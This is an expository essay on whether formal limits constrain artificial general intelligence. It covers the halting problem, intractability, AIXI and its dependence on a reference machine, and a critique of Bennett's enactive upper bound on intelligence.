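# Whether formal limits on intelligent behaviour constrain what artificial general intelligence can do

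## What a formal limit is and what it would take to bind a machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs or learns most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence is a machine far above human ability across nearly all tasks. One way to guess what such machines could do is to extrapolate from today's systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes another, which is to start from theory and look for the most that any machine could achieve. Several authors believe they have found such a limit, and that it is low enough to change what people should expect or fear from AI. For example, *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour and concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than other researchers have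 supposed.

Some of these arguments rest on formal limits. A formal limit is a statement, proved from explicit definitions, that no system of a given kind can do a given thing or exceed a given score. The halting problem is the best known example.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone can follow without judgement, such as the rules for long division. Proving that no algorithm can do a certain job requires a precise definition of an algorithm. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gave one by comparing a person calculating a number to a very simple machine, now called a Turing machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. Its condition and the symbol on the current square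 determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition.

One of Turing's example machines prints the sequence 010101... and has four conditions. It prints 0 and moves right in the first, moves right in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right in the fourth before returning to the first.

Turing then showed how to write any such table of instructions as a single whole number. The number for the 010101 machine has 47 digits. Because a number can go on a tape, one machine can take another machine's description as its input. A universal machine reads the description of any Turing machine and computes whatever that machine would have computed. Ordinary computers are universal machines, except that their memory is finite, and a neural network running on one is a program like any other.

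The halting problem is to find an algorithm that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. No such algorithm exists, and Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof. Suppose the algorithm exists. It could then be used to build a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and determines whether *p* would halt if given its own text. If *p* would halt, *q* goes into an endless loop, and otherwise *q* halts at once. When *q* is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

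Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in his paper, where the machines are meant to run for ever and the question he proved undecidable is whether a machine will go on producing digits without end. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952 and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958. (They still think a qualified credit to Turing is fair, since the framework is his.)

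The theorem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but it can still be possible to find out whether a particular program does. For example, a program could check each even number above two in order and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A mathematician or machine that settled the conjecture would therefore know whether the program halts, and the theorem would still hold.

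### Kinds of limit

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm solves it correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has. A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it in principle but needs resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, describes a standard case. Given a row of switches and a list of rules, the problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each rule names a position for each of three switches and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

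Problems are often called intractable without proof that they are. The central open question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku grid, which may take an hour to fill in but seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody had published a proof when Basu and Sabin wrote on 28 November 2026.

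A related algebraic question was settled that month. The permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the number of additions and multiplications a circuit needs to compute the permanent does not stay below any fixed power of *n*. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the minimum that the proofs establish is still less than exponential, whereas the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number of operations required remains unknown.

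Limits on inference from data are different because more computing power does not overcome them. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to ten, no amount of calculation will recover the numbers, and hearing the total again adds nothing. There are also physical limits. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a chip cannot send a signal to another chip a metre away in less than about three billionths of a second, whatever program they run.

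The last kind of claim is that something cannot be modelled at all, for example that no equations or program could reproduce the way a person keeps up a conversation. Such claims usually rest on a view of what minds or living things are. They may be right, but they are not formal limits unless someone defines their terms formally and proves them.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed more than forty results and theses that they thought relevant to AI, and sorted them by what stands in the way:

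- deduction: reasoning cannot always reach certainty, as with the halting problem or Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof in a given system;
- indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so the data cannot tell them apart;
- induction: a finite amount of experience fits many different rules, and does not single out the right one;
- tradeoffs: several desirable properties cannot all hold together, as in Arrow's theorem on voting methods;
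- intractability: a solution exists but takes too much time, memory or computing power to reach.

They attribute nearly all of these to a mismatch of size, such as having finite experience but infinitely many possible explanations. They have no separate category for physics, and they put limits on memory and computing power under intractability.

### Embodied and enactive views of mind

Other arguments for a ceiling start from the philosophy of mind. Embodied views hold that thinking depends on the body that does it. Enactivism holds that cognition is something an organism does with its body and surroundings, not a program running inside it. Bennett illustrates this with someone who solves a mathematical problem using pen and paper. For an enactivist, the writing is part of the thinking rather than a record of thinking done in the head, and no clear boundary at the skull separates the mind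 from its environment.

Bennett (2025) carries this over to machines in a later survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* He argues that the success of an AI system depends on the program, on the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. The same program may fail with different hardware or in a different environment, so he sees no point in claims about how intelligent the program is by itself. None of this rules out AGI, which he defines as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". His bound rests on the fact that any system people can build is finite and can draw only so many distinctions. Some other writers in this tradition conclude that only living organisms can have general intelligence. That is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument, since robots can have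 bodies too.

### From a limit to a conclusion about AGI

An argument that sets out from a limit and arrives at a conclusion about AGI has to take four steps:

1. There is a proof of the result.
2. The assumptions of the proof hold of real machines.
3. The ceiling lies low enough to matter.
4. If the conclusion is that machines fall short of people, then people escape the limit.

The halting problem has been proved undecidable, but not everything called an impossibility result has been proved. Brcic and Yampolskiy's own table lists the unexplainability of AI and Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) as unproved, and it qualifies the uncontrollability of AI with the words "under degenerate conditions". Researchers can also rely heavily on a conjecture before anyone has proved it. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026)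 describes one that computer scientists had relied on since 1999, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of problems like the switch puzzle must grow exponentially. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, and every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis lost its support.

Real machines almost meet the assumptions of the halting problem. The theorem is about machines with an unlimited tape, while a real computer, cut off from outside input, has a finite number of possible states. It must therefore eventually stop or repeat itself, and in principle a larger computer could watch it and find out which. But a single gigabyte of memory has about two to the power of eight billion states, far too many to check in practice, so it is fair to say that the halting problem binds every computer.

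Other theorems rest on less realistic assumptions. The "no free lunch" theorems state that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. But the problems people care about have regularities, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do beat others once problems have more structure. They also found that certain theorems in their survey were too specific or had hidden assumptions that limit their use.

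The halting problem sets a limit too high to seriously constrain programmers, and it has rarely kept them from writing a useful program. No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt, but the theorem allows one that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write and answers "cannot tell" for the rest. Programmers can also avoid the problem by design, for example by fixing in advance how many times a loop will run. An AGI would face the same limit and could use the same remedies.

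The refuted hypothesis about switch puzzles shows the same gap between theorem and practice, since the new algorithm that disproves it doesn't make any practical puzzle faster to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out when the algorithm begins to do better than trying every setting. Even the faster of its two versions tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Anyone who had used the hypothesis to predict what AI could do would have been wrong about the mathematics, but the error would not have affected the prediction.

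Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about limits in general. They list several that would bind a superintelligence, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and the halting problem, but say these do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing. Limits from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst case would require. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if large groups of AI systems working together are counted. They base this forecast, which no theorem supports, partly on the ability of digital systems to run faster and make exact copies of themselves.

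The comparison with people is often the weakest part of the argument. Turing modelled his machine on a person doing a calculation, and he justified its finite number of conditions by the limits of human memory. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) states the Church-Turing thesis as the claim that an idealised person with unlimited resources can compute exactly what some Turing machine can compute. If that is right, nobody following a definite method can solve the halting problem either.

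A defender of human superiority can reply that people do more than follow methods. That may well be true, but the reply works only if no program could imitate this extra ability. A further conjecture, which Genewein and colleagues call widely accepted, counts against that. It holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources, and a working brain looks like such a process. They mention a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. The proof about *q* cannot settle that dispute, because it assumes nothing about brains.

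## AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, and its dependence on a reference machine

The best known formal upper bound on intelligence comes from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. On one mathematical measure of intelligence, no agent can score higher than AIXI. It combines a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s with a standard method for planning ahead, but no computer can run it exactly.

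### Solomonoff induction

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to predict the next one. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor. The example comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

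Solomonoff's theory measures simplicity by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a trillion bits, since hardly any string of that length has a program much shorter than itself.

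Solomonoff induction starts with every program whose output agrees with the data so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. If the shortest program for the even numbers is 15 bits shorter than the shortest one for the longer formula, it starts with about 33,000 times the weight. The probability of each next symbol is the share of the total weight held by programs that print it next. When the symbol arrives, the programs that printed a different one drop out and the procedure repeats.

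Solomonoff induction learns very quickly. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution, and a predictor that knew the distribution would make *E* errors. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the known bound on the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes, which is *E* plus a number that grows no faster than the square root of *E*.

### From prediction to action

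AIXI has to act as well as predict. In each cycle it takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. The rewards define the goal, so the same framework covers chess, driving or any other task that a program can score.

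AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It therefore considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and weights them as Solomonoff induction does. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes its action in cycle *k* of a life of *m* cycles as one formula:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

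Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the braces show what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *q* that would return exactly these observations and rewards, from the first cycle to the last, if the agent took these actions, with short programs contributing most. The round brackets add up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima look ahead through the remaining cycles. The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the best action in response. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

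The formula has no separate rule for exploration. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

The Legg-Hutter score measures how well any agent does across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The policy π determines what the agent does in each situation, and *V* is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter think that even a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. They do not know how well a person would score, since much of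 the human brain is specialised for human senses.

AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this weighted sum, but it does not get the most reward in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI because, unlike Google's driving system, it does not start with a good deal of knowledge about roads. Genewein and colleagues add that a fair comparison would first give AIXI all the data used to train its rival. Even then, a specialised system might win on a particular benchmark, but AIXI must eventually win as the range of tasks widens.

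### Why AIXI can only be approximated

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a string requires knowing whether any shorter program that is still running will eventually print it, which is a form of the halting problem. A search can find shorter programs, but there is no general way to know when it has found the shortest.

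A program can approximate some uncomputable quantities by printing guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell when the guesses have become good. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, in this way. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and no algorithm can always detect such a tie. Another is that the original definition of expected reward over an infinite future assumes that the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter then defined a version of AIXI that a program can approximate. It uses a different definition of expected reward and accepts any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

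Even approaching AIXI takes a great deal of computation, however. Hutter describes a limited version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and allows each a time *t*. It does at least as well as any other agent under the same limits, but its computing time grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of just 1,000 bits, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that an approximation needing less computation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

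### Changing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. But any universal machine can run another machine's programs with a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant number of bits.

In passive prediction, the number of errors that Solomonoff induction makes on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the reference machine adds only a bounded number of errors, however long the sequence. The bound can still be large, and with a strange enough machine, Solomonoff induction might make thousands of errors before its predictions became good.

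In 2009 Hutter expected AIXI to be similarly independent of the reference machine, but noted that nobody had proved it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI does depend on the machine.

A bounded change in complexity can reverse the ranking of two policies. For example, suppose policy *p* earns a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and policy *q* does the reverse. If they do equally well everywhere else, only A and B affect the comparison.

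| Reference machine | Complexity of A | Complexity of B | Contribution to *p*'s score | Contribution to *q*'s score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |

Policy *p* is more intelligent than *q* on the first machine and less intelligent on the second, although neither policy's behaviour has changed. Each complexity changed by eight bits, which changes an environment's weight by a factor of 256 because complexity is an exponent in the score. If complexities can change by up to *c* bits, a ranking is guaranteed to hold only if one score is more than 2^(2*c*) times the other, or 65,536 times for eight bits.

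### Machines that make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter built reference machines that make AIXI behave badly. The reference machine determines AIXI's prior, which is the weight it gives each environment before seeing any data.

Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent that lives for *m* cycles. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the reference machine requires every program to begin with *m* extra bits. Each extra bit that is a 1 flips the agent's action in the corresponding cycle before it reaches the environment. All combinations of extra bits have equal weight, so either action is equally likely to arrive as a 0 or a 1. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

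The "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. This prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. While AIXI obeys, the hell environment predicts the same observations as the normal mixture of environments, so AIXI never sees evidence against it. In a version where AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects a reward below 0.01, the hell environment keeps a probability of about 99% while AIXI obeys.

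This can make AIXI worse than chance. Suppose AIXI must predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the prescribed policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI then receives an average reward of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. Solomonoff induction would have no lasting trouble with the same sequence, because a passive predictor sees the right answer after every guess. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it never takes the one that would disprove the threat.

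The score has the same weakness. An AIXI built on a bad reference machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a good one. Choosing a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment can also make any given AIXI score badly, if its first action there leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI on some reference machine.

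Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not mention a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy satisfies it when the class includes all computable environments. If another policy does better than a given policy somewhere, the two must act differently in some situation. A simple environment can lead up to that situation, then give a reward of 1 for ever if the agent acts as the given policy does and 0 for ever if it does not, so the other policy does worse there. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that acts at random.

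If AIXI is modified to explore more, its average reward is still guaranteed to approach the best available from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where the best available reward is close to zero. The extra exploration also includes actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

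### Whether a natural machine would solve the problem

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural. If researchers could agree on a natural reference machine, the bad cases might not matter. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would only slightly affect the scores of highly intelligent agents, which is plausible but unproven.

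Finding a natural machine has proved difficult. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a familiar one, but this leaves open which familiar machine to use. It can also still allow dogmatic machines. With the threshold of 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the familiar machine's programs. A translator in the other direction has to describe the prescribed policy, but this takes few bits for a policy such as doing nothing.

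Averaging over universal machines does not remove the need for a choice either, because someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that spreads its prior over all universal machines, and shows that this approach yields the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) accepts that simplicity depends on the language used for description, and proposes measuring it relative to the information a learner already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but someone who has a copy needs only the title. The paper proves that another predictor can do better than this form of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This makes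 the choice of machine less arbitrary, because the learner's knowledge determines it. However, the theorem is about prediction and does not guarantee that an agent will try the action that a dogmatic prior forbids.

### What the ceiling says about machines below it

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use AIXI as the upper end of a continuum of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems approach but never reach. They acknowledge the problem of the reference machine, noting that the constant overhead of translating between machines is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be to train systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That would steer a system towards the environments people care about, but its score would still depend on the reference machine. They say, however, that they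 do not use the score literally.

They also see AIXI as some support for current methods. A large model trained to predict text can be viewed as a rough version of Solomonoff induction that is feasible to compute, and adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI. They find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence this way, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Real agents are part of the world they act in, but AIXI considers only computable environments and so cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment, and repeats the warning that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

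Leike and Hutter proved that a computable agent can score as close to AIXI as anyone wants, even though AIXI itself is uncomputable. Their score gives very little weight to rewards in the distant future, so a computer could get this close by storing AIXI's actions for the first *k* cycles in a table, for a large enough *k*, and doing anything it liked afterwards. The table would be absurdly large. If the environment can return 100 different combinations of observation and reward in each cycle, ten cycles already allow 10²⁰ histories. The proof also gives no practical way to fill the table in. Limited computing power keeps real machines below AIXI's score, and the theorem does not establish how much intelligence a given amount of computing power can produce.

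AIXI gives no reason to expect AI to level off near human ability, because the ceiling applies to people too and nobody knows where a person would score. It also doesn't show that AI will go far beyond people. Genewein and colleagues expect no plateau near the human level, but they allow that diminishing returns might stop progress somewhere above it. Simple methods of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in score. A machine far below AIXI could still be far more capable than any person, or it could stop improving well short of human ability.

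Whether an agent ranks far below AIXI also depends on the reference machine, since on some machines an agent that does nothing ranks near the top. Bennett sees this as a sign of a deeper mistake, which he calls computational dualism, of treating software as a mind separate from the hardware that interprets it. He proposes a different upper bound, which he argues is objective.

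## Bennett's enactive upper bound, step by step

A program does nothing until some machine interprets it, so Bennett considers claims about software alone to be subjective. In his paper on computational dualism (posted in 2023, published in 2024), he treats a system's body and behaviour as part of its environment and derives an upper bound on intelligence from that description.

### Software and its interpreter

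Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the brain's pineal gland. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) argues that AI researchers have repeated this mistake, with a Turing machine in place of the gland. He writes AIXI's results as f₁(f₂(f₃)), where f₃ is AIXI's program, f₂ is the machine that interprets it and f₁ is the environment that returns the rewards. Changing f₂ can change the rewards even if f₃ stays the same.

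Ordinary software depends on its interpreter in the same way. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, give the example of an instruction in machine code, the lowest level of software. It might make a processor copy a 32-bit value from memory, but only because engineers built circuits that respond to it that way, and the same bits would do something else with different circuits.

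This is a good objection to claims that leave the interpreter out, but a claim can specify one. The claim that a program sorts every list correctly when a standard Python interpreter runs it is objectively true or false. Likewise, AIXI objectively gets the highest Legg-Hutter score on the reference machine that defines both. Bennett accepts that treating software separately works well for standard applications on standard hardware, but he thinks it becomes a problem for agents that interact with the world.

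Claims about hardware would not satisfy Bennett either, because physics determines what hardware does, much as hardware determines what software does. There may also be deeper layers that nobody knows about. He therefore looks for a description of the environment that holds no matter what the lowest layer turns out to be.

### States, programs and vocabularies

Bennett starts with a set of environment states, Φ, and assumes only that the states differ from one another and that one holds at a time. A declarative program is any set of these states, and it is true when the environment is in one of them. It is more like a yes-or-no fact about the world than an ordinary computer program, because it contains no instructions. The set of all declarative programs is P.

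For example, suppose the environment is a lamp that is off in state 1, dim in state 2 and bright in state 3. Three of its eight possible programs are:

- *a* = {1, 2}: the lamp is not bright
- *b* = {1, 3}: the lamp is not dim
- *c* = {2, 3}: the lamp is on

Any body can realise only some programs, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. A robot's vocabulary might include signals from its sensors and movements of its motors. The vocabulary defines an abstraction layer, the part of the environment in which the system's cognition takes place. Bennett and colleagues treat vocabularies as finite because bodies extend in space. Bennett's thesis appeals to the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a bounded region of space can hold.

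A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state. The vocabulary {*a*, *b*, *c*} gives seven statements. The set {*a*, *b*, *c*} is not one of them, because a lamp that is on must be either dim or bright.

A completion of a statement contains all of the statement's programs and possibly more, so it describes the world in at least as much detail. A statement's extension is the set of all its completions, including the statement itself. A statement's weakness is the number of statements in its extension.

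| Statement | Meaning | Extension | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | nothing asserted | all seven statements | 7 |
| {*a*} | not bright | {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} | 3 |
| {*b*} | not dim | {*b*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} | 3 |
| {*c*} | on | {*c*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*} | 3 |
| {*a*, *b*} | off | {*a*, *b*} | 1 |
| {*a*, *c*} | dim | {*a*, *c*} | 1 |
| {*b*, *c*} | bright | {*b*, *c*} | 1 |

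Real circuits can have the same structure. Bennett's example is a NAND gate, a component whose output is 1 unless both inputs are 1. If *a* means that the first input is 1, *b* that the second input is 1, and *c* that the output is 1, then any two of them can be true together but all three cannot, so the gate has the same seven statements as the lamp. Engineers can build a whole computer from NAND gates.

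### Tasks, policies and utility

A task consists of inputs and correct outputs. An input is a statement that partly describes a situation, and its possible outputs are its completions. In chess, an input could be a sequence of moves after which White can still win, and a correct output could be a continuation in which White wins. For an organism, the correct outputs could be those in which it stays alive.

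Suppose the lamp task has the single input {*a*}, which means "not bright". The possible outputs are {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. If the only correct output is {*a*, *b*}, the lamp should be off whenever it is not bright.

A policy is also a statement. It restricts the system to outputs that complete both the input and the policy. A policy π is correct if it permits all the correct outputs and no others:

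E(I) ∩ E(π) = O

Here E(I) is the set of possible outputs for all the inputs, E(π) is the extension of the policy, and O is the set of correct outputs. ∩ denotes the elements that two sets have in common.

Two of the seven statements, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, are correct policies for this task. The policy {*b*}, "never dim", has three completions, but only {*a*, *b*} also completes the input. The policy {*a*, *b*}, "always off", permits only {*a*, *b*}. Of the other five statements, { } and {*a*} permit all three possible outputs, {*c*} and {*a*, *c*} permit only dim, and {*b*, *c*} permits no possible output.

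The utility of a task is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. It measures how much weaker a correct policy can be than the task requires. Here the weakest correct policy is {*b*}, with weakness 3, and there is one correct output, so the utility is 2.

Learning means using a small task to choose a policy that will also be correct on a larger one. Bennett calls the smaller task the child and the larger one a parent. A parent has all the child's inputs and correct outputs, and at least one more input. For example, an organism's past behaviour is a child of everything it will have to do in its life.

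The lamp task can grow in ways that favour either policy:

| Inputs | Correct outputs | {*b*}, never dim | {*a*, *b*}, always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | correct | correct |
| {*a*}, {*c*} | {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} | correct | wrong |
| {*a*}, {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} | wrong | correct |

If we add the input {*c*} (on), with the correct output {*b*, *c*} (bright), "always off" becomes too strict and only {*b*} still works. If we instead add the input {*b*} (not dim), and the only correct output is still {*a*, *b*}, "never dim" is too permissive because it allows the lamp to be bright, so only {*a*, *b*} works. Someone whose lamp flickers on the dim setting might want the first larger task, and someone trying to save electricity might want the second, but we can't tell from the original example which one is wanted.

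Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest correct policy, which here is {*b*}. He summarises it as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." This differs from preferring short explanations, since the short sentence "all things are blue crabs" rules out nearly everything. He regards length as a matter of form and weakness as a matter of function.

However, weakness depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the lamp's vocabulary gains a program *d* = {1}, which is true only when the lamp is off. The weakness of "not dim" rises from 3 to 5, while that of "on" stays at 3. If the extra program is instead true only when the lamp is dim, "on" has weakness 5 and "not dim" has weakness 3. AIXI depends on a reference machine in a similar way, although Bennett can reply that a vocabulary is a physical fact about a body, whereas a reference machine is an arbitrary choice.

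Weakness also depends on form to some extent. With *d* in the vocabulary, the statements {*d*} and {*a*, *b*} both mean that the lamp is off and are true in exactly the same state, but {*d*} has weakness 4 and {*a*, *b*} has weakness 2.

### The upper bound

Bennett wants a bound that covers every possible body, so he needs to compare vocabularies as well as policies. He defines an "uninstantiated task", a function that takes a vocabulary and returns a version of the same task in that vocabulary. He can then ask which body would be best for a job.

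Proposition 1 in the computational dualism paper is the upper bound. It states that the most intelligent choice for an uninstantiated task is the vocabulary that maximises utility, together with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. The proof has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to generalise from few examples. This is a definition.
2. The weakest correct policies are the most likely to generalise. This comes from an earlier theorem.
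3. Utility measures how weak the correct policies in a vocabulary can be, so the vocabulary with the highest utility allows the weakest ones.
4. Choosing the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary therefore gives the highest possible chance of generalising.

Bennett adds that utility is highest when the vocabulary is P, which contains every program. Nobody can build a system with that vocabulary if P is infinite, so he regards the bound as unattainable in practice.

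The lamp example shows a problem with using utility to compare vocabularies, since a vocabulary with higher utility may offer no better policy. With all eight programs in P, there are 38 statements instead of seven. Suppose the input is still {*a*} and an output is correct if it contains both *a* and *b*. The correct policies are still {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, but their weaknesses are now 14 and 4. There are four correct outputs, so the utility rises from 2 to 10, even though the learner has the same two policies to choose from. Bennett acknowledges that utility can rise just because the language has grown.

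Bennett's thesis describes the real environment as infinite, which is also a problem for the bound. If Φ is infinite, every policy made of finitely many programs has the same infinite weakness in P. Weakness then cannot rank these policies, and subtracting one infinite number from another gives no definite utility. The proposition would need a different measure of weakness to cover this case.

### The theorem about weak policies

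Step 2 comes from Bennett's *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). A learner knows a small task and has to choose a policy for an unknown parent of it. Bennett assumes that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely, and concludes that the weakest correct policy is the most likely to be correct on the parent.

The proof counts statements that are not possible outputs for any known input, which can be called unseen statements. It gives this formula:

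probability of generalising = 2^(unseen statements the policy permits) / 2^(all unseen statements)

The lamp task has four unseen statements: { }, {*b*}, {*c*} and {*b*, *c*}. The policy {*b*} permits {*b*} and {*b*, *c*}, so its probability of generalising is 2²/2⁴, or 1/4. The policy {*a*, *b*} permits none of the four, so its probability is 1/16. On this count, the weaker policy, {*b*}, is four times as likely to generalise.

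The definitions of a task and a correct policy give a different result. A correct policy must permit exactly the correct outputs, so for any fixed inputs, each policy is correct for only one set of outputs.

There are 64 sets of statements that include the input {*a*}. One is the original set of inputs, and another contains all seven statements, which the definition of a task does not allow. This leaves 62 larger sets of inputs. The policies {*b*} and {*a*, *b*} are each correct on 62 tasks, one for each of these sets. Three of these tasks are the same for both policies, so each policy is correct on 59 tasks where the other is wrong. If every task is equally likely, the two policies are equally likely to generalise.

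The same argument applies to any finite vocabulary. For every larger set of inputs, each policy that is correct on the small task is correct on exactly one parent task, however weak or strong the policy is. Under the uniform distribution, these policies are therefore equally likely to be correct on the parent task, as the "no free lunch" theorems would suggest. Weak policies can still have an advantage if some tasks are more likely than others, but the theorem does not assume that.

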